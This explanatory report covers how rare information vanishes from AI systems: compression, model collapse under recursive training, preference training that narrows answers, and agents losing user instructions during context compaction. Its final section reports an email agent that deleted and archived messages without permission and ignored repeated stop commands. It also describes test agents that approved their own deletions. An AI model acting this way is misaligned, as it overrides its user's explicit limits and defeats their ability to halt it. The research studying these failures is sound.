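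Changing the training loss is another option. *DB-LLM* (2024) found that models with extremely low-bit weights favoured common tokens over rarer ones by a factor of about 1.6, and proposed a distillation loss to counter this.

To find cases that nobody has thought to protect, Hooker and colleagues suggest running the original and compressed networks on the same images and sending those on which they disagree most to a human expert. This requires no labels for attributes such as age or sex, and on CelebA it picked out a disproportionate number of uncommon faces. The expert still has to separate serious errors from the ambiguous and mislabelled images that made up much of the ImageNet sample.

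## Models trained on the output of earlier models

A rare case can also disappear when models learn from text that earlier models wrote, even if every model is large enough to hold it. This is because every sample of text leaves something out. The damage builds up over generations of such training, and researchers call it model collapse.

Suppose one sentence in 10,000 in a collection of medical text warns of a particular side effect. The simplest model of the collection is a table that lists every kind of sentence with its exact frequency. The model writes 10,000 sentences by drawing at random from the table, and the next model is a new table made by counting those sentences. On average the warning comes up once, but the chance that it never comes up is

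(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

If the warning doesn't appear in the sentences used to build a new table, that table gives it a frequency of zero, and no later table can restore it. If each model learns only from the previous model's sentences, the chance that the warning has vanished is about 53% after two generations and 63% after three.

The warning's expected frequency nevertheless stays at one in 10,000, because it sometimes comes up two or three times by luck and the next table then makes it too common. After ten generations the warning has vanished in 84% of cases, and in the other 16% it is on average about six times too common. If there were 1,000 different warnings, each as rare as this one, they would make up a tenth of the text at the start and still about a tenth after ten generations, but only about 160 of them would be left. Measuring only the total share of warnings would miss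 this loss.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give a general formula. If something should occur c times in the first sample, the chance that it has vanished after k generations is about

exp(−c gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ).

The table applies this to samples of 10,000 sentences.

| Original frequency | Vanished after 1 generation | After 3 | After 10 | After 100 |
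|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 0.9% | 18% | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14% |

The time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Words are lost only because each generation passes on a limited number of sentences; the frequency tables have room for everything, and the procedure does not favour common sentences. A lost word cannot return within the chain, but anyone who has kept the original text can restore it.

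### The experiments in *Nature*

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this sampling loss statistical approximation error and treats it as the main cause of collapse, alongside two others. Functional expressivity error arises when a model is not flexible enough to represent the data, for example when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as the choice of training loss. These errors can worsen the sampling loss or partly offset it. For instance, a neural network can give some probability to a sentence it has never seen, so it may not lose a rare sentence as completely as the table of frequencies does.

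In early collapse, models lose the tail, the many cases that are each rare. In late collapse, their output also becomes less varied. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of values drawn from the previous curve, the variance eventually falls to zero. According to Suresh and colleagues, this takes roughly as many generations as there are values in each sample. With samples of 10,000 values, the variance would therefore take thousands of generations to disappear, but a one-in-10,000 event could disappear in the first generation.

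Shumailov and colleagues ran their language experiment on OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter model. Further training on a set of Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on similar articles from 115 to 34. For each 64-token block of the training text, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset, and the process continued for nine generations. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points if later generations trained on none of the original text. When the researchers included a random 10% of it in every generation, the damage was minor.

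Later models lost rare cases from the original data and produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability. They also produced false rare cases that the first model would never have produced. For example, given a passage about church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The models in this experiment generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step, rather than by random sampling. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, point out that such methods over-represent common patterns even if the model is perfect. A rare case then becomes rarer on average, not just by chance. If each generation produces it 10% less often than the one before, its expected frequency falls by about two-thirds in ten generations. The experiment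 therefore cannot show how much damage random sampling alone would cause.

### Keeping the original data

These experiments used little or none of the original data after the first generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, considered it more realistic to assume that generated text accumulates alongside the original data. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the original data came from models. In one version, each new model learned only from its predecessor's stories. In the other, it learned from the original stories and all those generated since.

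The error on original test stories rose with each generation when new synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. The accumulating datasets were also larger, but size did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large datasets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

The researchers explain the result with linear regression, in which each model predicts a number from d inputs and learns from T examples per generation. Each generation adds random noise of variance σ² to the answers. After n generations, the expected errors are

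Replacing: n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d / (T − d − 1).

The i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² of the original squared error. After ten generations, the squared error is 10 times the original if each batch replaces the last, and 1.55 times if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

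A model can learn from synthetic data alone without collapsing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model collapses only if unstable sources feed into its data, directly or through other models.

These results concern average error, which can stay low while rare cases disappear. In the medical example, keeping the original sentences ensures that the warning stays in the data. But there is about a 6% chance that none of the next nine batches repeats it, in which case its frequency falls to one in 100,000. Gu and colleagues used invented biographies to show that a model can fail to learn a fact that appears too seldom in its training data. Developers who train on only a sample of the accumulated text might also miss the warning.

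Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a loss of this kind in an image model trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. When they added each generation's output to the existing training data, the model's error rose much more slowly than when the output replaced that data. With accumulation, the faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to generate smaller details such as glasses and accessories.

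### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the disagreement over model collapse is about what the term means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern average error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or an increase without limit. Four concern the shape of the data: its variety shrinks, distinct groups disappear or blur together, the tail disappears, or false data appear. The eighth is that additional data improve a model less than before.

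Researchers can therefore disagree about the same result. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that collapse was avoidable because the error had stopped rising. The bell-curve proof can also mislead. The fitted curve narrows, but the drift of its mean, rather than the loss of its tails, makes its distance from the original grow without limit.

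Schaeffer and colleagues expect that models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data will avoid a catastrophic rise in average error. They also expect some real tail data to be lost, though they cannot say how much or how quickly. As far as they knew, nobody had worked out whether accumulating data, which limits average error, also preserves the tail.

They also calculate how long total collapse, in which only one kind of output is left, would take in a model like the table of frequencies. The number of generations is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original data. With text on the scale of the internet, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. The tail can disappear much sooner. If a collection contained 10,000 equally common kinds of sentence and each sample had 10,000 sentences, total collapse would take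 tens of thousands of generations, but 37% of the kinds would be missing after the first.

### Real training sets and their filters

Developers do not discard their old data when they train a new model. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. They also note that leading developers already hold large collections of text from before AI writing became common. Developers are also getting better at filtering out poor text, but the share of human writing online is falling. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, cite an estimate that AI had generated about 30% of the internet by 2025. The share in training sets may be quite different, since developers select what they use.

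Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested a mixture of this kind on small Llama and Gemma models. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote the whole dataset, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text. The human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. This test is harsher than normal practice because no earlier human text survived unchanged.

A model is more confident about text it wrote than about text it has not seen. One method therefore changes the training loss to ignore any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. With this loss, models could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed. The method does not require anyone to identify the synthetic text. But the tokens that still count include errors as well as rare facts, and in a simulation with a bell curve, a threshold that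 was too low could make the variance grow out of control.

A more common remedy is to filter generated data by comparing it with trusted real data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can backfire if the trusted data cover only part of what the model should learn. For example, a hospital that sees few patients with a disease might reject realistic generated records of that disease because they differ from its own.

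If a filter always prefers data close to one fixed target, variety provably shrinks towards zero, even when all earlier data are kept. In one simulation, the data formed groups of unequal size and each generation added 500 examples. The table shows the results after 200 generations.

| Training data | Spread left, compared with the start | Share of the smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated, no filter | 100% | 24% |
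| Accumulated, filtered | 7% | 16% |
| Replaced, no filter | 56% | 21% |
| Replaced, filtered | 0% | 1% |

Filtering removed far more variety than replacing the data did. Using more examples per generation reduces the loss from sampling but did not stop the loss from filtering. The smallest group in the simulation was still fairly common, so the results do not show what would happen to a one-in-10,000 case.

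Qiao and colleagues also divided photographs of ten kinds of object unevenly among ten parties and filtered generated images using each party's share as a reference. Three existing filters kept less varied images than random selection did, scoring 0.35 to 0.47 for variety compared with 0.48. References that combined information from all ten parties, without sharing the photographs, raised the score to 0.57 or 0.58. With faces, which are much more alike, even references based on one party's share did better than random selection.

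A similar problem appeared in a small test with Llama 2 7B. Keeping only the generated news summaries that best matched a reference set about technology made the model do worse on other topics than keeping summaries at random. A filter with a representative reference did help in the same study's image experiments, so whether filtering protects a rare case depends largely on whether the reference includes it. Selecting outputs that people prefer can also reduce variety.

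Filters designed for other purposes can also remove rare material. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of C4, the web collection that Conklin and colleagues used to measure compression. Its developers discarded any page containing one of about 400 offensive words. This removed abusive pages, but also pages where members of a marginalised group had reclaimed a slur. Jarvis and colleagues worry that automatic detectors of AI text could likewise discard unusual human writing.

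### Small languages and dialects

Jarvis and colleagues argue that collapse will first affect communities with little text online. Generated text is easy to produce, so its volume may depend mainly on how many people use AI, while the volume of human text online depends more on money and access. Suppose two languages have the same number of speakers, but one has 100 human-written pages online and the other has one. If AI adds 50 pages to each, generated text makes up a third of the first language's pages and 98% of the second's.

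These communities may also find it harder to replace the lost information. In a theoretical model that Jarvis and colleagues cite, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 10,000 real examples, but 100,000 if a tenth of the examples are synthetic. A small language may not have that much text, and collecting more is expensive.

Jarvis and colleagues' own experiment provides only weak support. They used GPT-2, an older model, to measure the perplexity of sentences in several languages before and after adding generated text. Indonesian and Albanian started with higher perplexity than English and French, which puts them nearer the tail, but the generated text changed perplexity most for Swedish and Polish. They call the result preliminary and acknowledge that widely used languages could suffer first if synthetic text made up the same share of every language.

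People can also counteract the loss by choosing what they ask a model to write. Multilingual models usually answer in the language of the request, so the amount of Albanian they produce depends on how many people ask for it as well as on its share of the training data. Such requests may keep a language in the data without preserving its variety. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect collections with language models, notes that a dialect's distinctive features are often rare words and constructions with strong social meaning. A model could therefore keep writing in a dialect while losing the features that matter most to the dialect's speakers.

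## Models trained towards preferred answers

Preference training can make an answer vanish because people like another one slightly better, whereas recursive training can lose a rare sentence because a sample happens to miss it. After a language model has learned to predict general text, developers use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. The second model's score for an answer is the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

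Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that maximising the reward alone makes a model's output collapse. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that training maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward:

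π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has no limit on storage. If an answer all but disappears under it, the cause is the objective and not a lack of room.

### From a 60% majority to 98% of replies

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two replies to a question about a medicine, a short one or one that adds a warning about a rare side effect. If 60% of raters prefer the short reply, the usual method of fitting rewards gives it a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula then takes the raters' odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the odds of the short reply become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives it about 98% of the time.

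| β | Replies with the warning, if 40% of raters prefer it | If 20% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, treat this as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, a range in which the answer preferred by a modest majority gets nearly all the probability. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same result for whole problem-solving strategies.

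Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the effect of disagreement among raters. They trained Llama 3.1 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions, each expressing one side of a cultural value such as individualism or collectivism, and rewarded one side. To simulate disagreement, they reversed the preference on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. With the weakest penalty, the models favoured the rewarded side on 92% of new questions when the simulated raters were unanimous, 93% when they split 75 to 25, and 70% when they split 55 to 45. These figures are rough, because many of the models put less than half their probability on the two answer letters. But a dissenting quarter of the raters made no visible difference, and the reward model had learned to score the majority's answer higher on nearly every question.

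An answer that starts out rare can survive under this objective. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rarer answer becomes as likely as a more common one when its reward is higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio between their original probabilities. If the reply with the warning started out 1,000 times less likely than the short one, it would become equally likely at β = 0.1 if two thirds of raters preferred it. At β = 0.01, 52% would be enough. Strong optimisation can therefore make a rare answer more likely as well as remove one, provided that the model produces the answer often enough in training for the reward to take effect.

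Raters tend to favour the common answer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that raters systematically prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this preference holds even between equally correct answers, and that collecting more comparisons does not remove it. When an answer leaves out a warning, the reward reflects the resulting harm only if the raters think of that harm.

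### Two correct answers with the same reward

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human preferences with an automatic check that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two correct answers have equal rewards, so the formula keeps them in their original proportions at every β. A correct answer that the original model rarely gave stays rare compared with the usual correct answer.

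In practice, training can make a model stop giving an answer even when that answer is rewarded. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a three-billion-parameter model for writing either 1 or 2 and asked it to choose at random. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary training runs produced a model that wrote only one number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the way training proceeds. The model learns from its own answers, so a common answer collects more updates than a rare one. In a simplified model without a penalty, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers changes as

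d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where aᵢ is the amount by which the reward for answer i exceeds the current average. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 20% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 70% of the time. If it follows this equation until it is right 99% of the time, it gives the first correct answer 92% of the time and the second 7%. The odds between them have gone from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1, although both always earned the same reward.

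With a penalty, the best solution still has the original odds of 2 to 1, so Sinha and colleagues overstate the problem when they call this collapse inevitable and say that penalties only soften it. But a weak penalty does little to move the model back towards the best solution, which may be why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs did not reach it.

### Which stage removes the variety

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, before any rewards are used. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety after each stage in Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers published the intermediate versions. The study drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original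 model's variety.

| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Rewards for verified answers | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

The Think version, which reasons before it answers, lost most of its variety while learning to imitate about 2.3 million answers from just two other models, before any training on preferences or rewards. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model. Imitating a broader set of sources restored a good part of the variety, and preference training then reduced it again. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise finds that imitation can increase or decrease variety. Some models start out more varied than the target data and others less, and fine-tuning can bring both kinds closer to it.

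A third group of versions skipped the first two stages and learned from rewards alone. They kept 93% of the original variety on average, probably in part because training had changed them so little. Their accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems was 50–61%, compared with 56% for the original model and 93% for Think. The result is therefore weak evidence that training on rewards preserves variety.

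### Errors among the rare answers

Much of what post-training removes is worth removing. Before post-training, a model's unusual answers to a mathematics problem are mostly mistakes, and removing them makes the remaining answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring variety again among correct answers only. By this measure, 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests.

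Keeping more variety can also make a model worse. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the usual penalty with a reversed one that discourages a model from abandoning any of its original answers. The usual penalty gave better results in mathematics, probably because the reversed one left the model too random. In a widely used set of human preference comparisons, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is thought to be noise. Where disagreement is noise, favouring the majority cancels out individual raters' errors.

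Creative writing has no single correct answer, so it is harder to judge whether better stories are worth a loss of variety. An automated judge preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, but the stories had lost 63% of their variety, so different readers would get much the same story.

Narrowing a model's range of answers does the most damage when the common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception.

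### Gone, seldom sampled or recoverable with a prompt

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised objective gives a probability above zero to every answer the original model could produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. Slocum and colleagues use the same formula to argue that the penalty causes collapse. An answer with a probability of one in 4 × 10¹⁷ is still possible, but too unlikely for anyone to ever see.

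Counting answers cannot show whether a model has lost an answer or just gives it rarely. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of appearing among 16 samples. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, which lowered accuracy on mathematics by 18 to 32 points but did not bring back the variety. They conclude that the collapse is in the weights. This means that training has changed which answers the weights favour, but not necessarily that it has removed the others.

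Models trained towards preferred answers often still hold less common ones, because a different prompt brings them out. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers together with their probabilities, and this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers works about as well or better. When GPT-4o could list up to 100 answers to simple questions with many valid answers, it covered 93% of the valid ones. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers chat systems place around each message make answers more alike, even when the sampling is set to be more random.

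An explicit request does not always work. Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 to imitate answers from one side of each cultural value, then told it which side to take on new questions. The original model could follow instructions towards either side on 88% of the questions, but after training this fell to 0.9%. The model's score at identifying which of two actions matched a described value also fell, from 76% to 11%, so mostly the model was not recognising the right action and then refusing to choose it.

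Two further results suggest that the other perspective was still in the weights. When the researchers removed the answer options and asked the model to argue for the untrained side in its own words, its answers still leaned towards that side. They scored 5.1 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement, compared with about 6.3 for the original model. The researchers then briefly trained the model to recognise which action fits which value. Its ability to follow instructions towards either side rose to 95%, though it still favoured the trained side on 90% of questions when no side was specified. The recovery extended to topics that neither round of training had covered. Since the recognition questions resembled the instructions in the test, some of the improvement may be new learning.

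These perspectives and simple lists appear many times in a model's training data. None of the studies tested whether a rare fact, such as the side effect in the warning, survives post-training.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest change is to draw the example answers from many different models instead of one or two, as Karouzos and colleagues advise. In Olmo 3, this affected when the answers lost variety more than how much variety was left at the end, so they expect the training objective has to change too.

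Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into one part, with weight β, that keeps the model's answers likely under the original model, and another, with weight α, that rewards variety. If two answers start out equally likely, the odds of the preferred one become 1.5 to the power 1/α, so the model can match the raters' 60–40 split at α = 1 whatever the value of β. Quality fell when α was that high, and intermediate values worked best. Ordinary DPO remained better on easy and medium mathematics problems, but on the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts at each, the more varied model solved 10% more. The method helps when someone can check many attempts and keep the right one.

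GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Every answer above a quality threshold gets the same basic reward, plus a bonus that cancels the advantage of more familiar answers. At β = 0.001, a good answer 1,000 times rarer than the most familiar one needs a bonus of only 0.007. In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs then produced both about equally often without becoming less accurate. On creative questions, a small model gave more distinct kinds of answer and scored higher with an independent reward model. By another measure, though, its answers were still less varied in meaning than the original model's. Bad answers also get the bonus if the reward model wrongly scores them above the threshold.

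Sinha and colleagues divided each answer's reward by the share of the current batch with the same answer. They tested this on three kinds of puzzle for which every valid solution is known.

| Puzzle | Valid solutions found, standard training | With rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional reconstruction | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules | 10% | 61% |

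The method needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is simple for a puzzle and much harder for an essay. It also needs a suitable batch size. With only four answers per batch, it found 18% of the solutions to the cause-and-effect puzzles.

Other methods use the training comparisons to favour rare or novel answers. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which selects good but rare answers as the preferred ones, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

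Dierking and colleagues let the developer state how often each perspective should appear, and penalise the model for departing from that mix. In two preliminary tests, the penalty moved the mix on one cultural value closer to the target while rewards pushed the model towards one side of a second value. The penalty applies only to values the developer lists, so it would not protect a warning that nobody thought to list.

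## An email assistant that lost its instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on her Mac mini, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her request ended with "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) describes screenshots in which she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within three minutes. The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

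Yue blamed compaction, the replacement of an agent's working history with a summary. Her large inbox triggered this process, and she wrote, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction." In IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she says the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which made her overconfident. A test with a short history cannot reveal a fault that appears only when the history is long.

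The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue herself. But her orders to stop came after the deletions had begun, so the loss of her first instruction does not explain why the agent ignored them.

### How an agent replaces its history

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. At every step, an agent sends the model the user's messages, the model's own replies and the results of its actions, such as a page of emails. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when this history passes a set length. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, sends the whole history to the model with a fixed request for a summary. The summary then replaces the history in all later steps, a process called compaction. The next compaction summarises that summary and whatever the agent has done since.

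The full history usually stays in storage, but the agent no longer works from it. Writing a new summary from the full history for every question would be slow and expensive. For a history of 800,000 tokens and the model Claude Fable 5, Tirmazi and colleagues put the cost at $13 and the wait at about 26 minutes per question.

The wording of the request for a summary affects what the summary keeps. Anthropic's standard request covers anything that would help the model make progress on the task, such as its current state and next steps. To make progress, the model needs to know the goal but not the restrictions. An agent that has lost the instruction to wait for approval can still sort and delete emails, and may even finish sooner. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that summaries drop constraints first because the agent can continue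 without them, even though it needs them to continue correctly.

OpenClaw uses a different request, called the Pi prompt, which includes a section for the user's constraints and preferences. If Yue's account is right, the agent lost her instruction even though the summary had a section for it.

### Repeating the incident with 460 emails

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an inbox of 460 emails, mostly from the Enron collection, a public archive of company email. They told an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but added "don't act until I tell you to". When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it using the Pi prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never approved a deletion.

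In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). In the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction, it deleted emails in 28 (37%). The sessions were not fully independent, because the researchers made 20 runs up to compaction and continued each one in five ways. The comparison therefore rests on 20 summaries, five of which kept the instruction.

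When the scripted user restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The missing instruction therefore caused many of the violations, but restating it did not prevent them all. In one session the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summaries may have contributed by changing the goal as well as dropping the restriction. One summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

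### Fifteen rules in longer histories

Wang and colleagues then built a broader test, CONPACT, for what they call side constraints. These are instructions about how to carry out a task, and they continue to apply to later steps. The team wrote 15 constraints, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" and a request for metric units. They inserted one at a time into the user's first message in a history of about 100,000 tokens and had a model compact the history. Another model then judged whether the constraint was still in the summary. Its verdicts matched a person's on all 50 summaries in a sample.

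The histories came from agents using tools, long research tasks and ordinary chats. GPT-5.4-mini, which has a larger context window, received histories of 220,000 tokens. The table shows how often the rule survived.

| Model and summary prompt | Agent with tools | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
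| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The methods tested preserved an average of 17% of the rules, but results varied widely. Two methods that do not write summaries, one of which keeps only the last five turns, preserved almost none. The open models' summaries preserved about 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini's about half. The chats were the hardest, perhaps because each history joined more than 100 separate conversations, which could make a rule from the first one look out of date.

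The summaries lost these rules even though they had room for them. They were usually a few hundred tokens long, in context windows of well over 100,000, and a rule takes only a sentence. They also stayed about the same length when the history grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The instructions for writing the summary mattered more. When the researchers extended Anthropic's prompt with an instruction to preserve every lasting constraint, the survival rate in the chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3.

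Summaries lost more rules when the histories were longer. In the agent histories, the best open-model summaries kept about 90% of the rules at 10,000 tokens, but only 36% at 100,000. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, summaries kept 36% of rules from the beginning of a history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end, just before the request for a summary. Halving the history raised the share kept from the beginning to 59%, but barely changed the share kept from the end. Summaries are therefore most likely to miss a rule that the user states at the start of a long task, as Yue did.

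Repeating a rule made the summary more likely to keep it, with most of the gain coming in the first ten repetitions. Putting "This is an important constraint" in front of the rule also helped, raising its survival rate from 9% to 22% in one setting. Neither repetition nor stated importance guaranteed that a rule would survive.

Every rule in the test appeared equally often but the stakes differed, which allows a comparison that studies of rare facts seldom make. Rules about harmless preferences, such as using metric units, tended to survive most often in the models' summaries. Rules about how to reach an answer survived least often, and in several settings rules about which actions the agent may take survived no more often than those. The summaries therefore did not favour the rules whose violation could do the most damage. With only three rules of each kind, differences in wording may explain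 some of the gap.

### From a missing rule to a broken one

To see how the losses affected behaviour, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b tools and let it respond freely to requests that tested six of the rules. One request was to email a colleague, though the user had earlier told the agent only to draft messages. The table leaves out responses too unclear to judge.

| What the model had in its context | Rule followed |
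|---|---|
| Full history, rule never stated | 27.8% |
| Full history, rule stated | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

With only the summary, the model followed the rule only slightly more often than if the user had never stated it. Even with the full history, where the rule appeared 100,000 tokens back, the model broke it about a quarter of the time. A short summary followed by the rule worked better than the full history.

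The researchers' remedy uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each message from the user as it arrives and copy any lasting rule into a separate list. The system adds the list after every summary and never summarises it. The list captured 90–95% of the rules in the three kinds of history. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the rule rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Reading the user's messages took at most 13 seconds per history.

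These results are for inserted rules, most of which included the words "for the rest of this session". The small model is instructed to skip anything that applies only to the current task and to leave out doubtful cases. Yue's instruction concerned one inbox and one task, so the model might have left it off the list.

Wang and colleagues also looked at 126 constraints that people wrote in real software requests. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them, but the model still chose the answer that respected the constraint 80–86% of the time, compared with 93–98% when the researchers added the constraint back. The agent had produced these histories with the constraints in its context, so the summary may have kept traces of them from its earlier work.

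### Benchmark scores that hide the loss

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program without its source code. Lowering the length at which compaction began from 380,000 tokens to 160,000 raised the number of compactions per run from about two to 15 for GPT-5.4. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, although results on one of the three benchmarks varied too much to be informative. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38.

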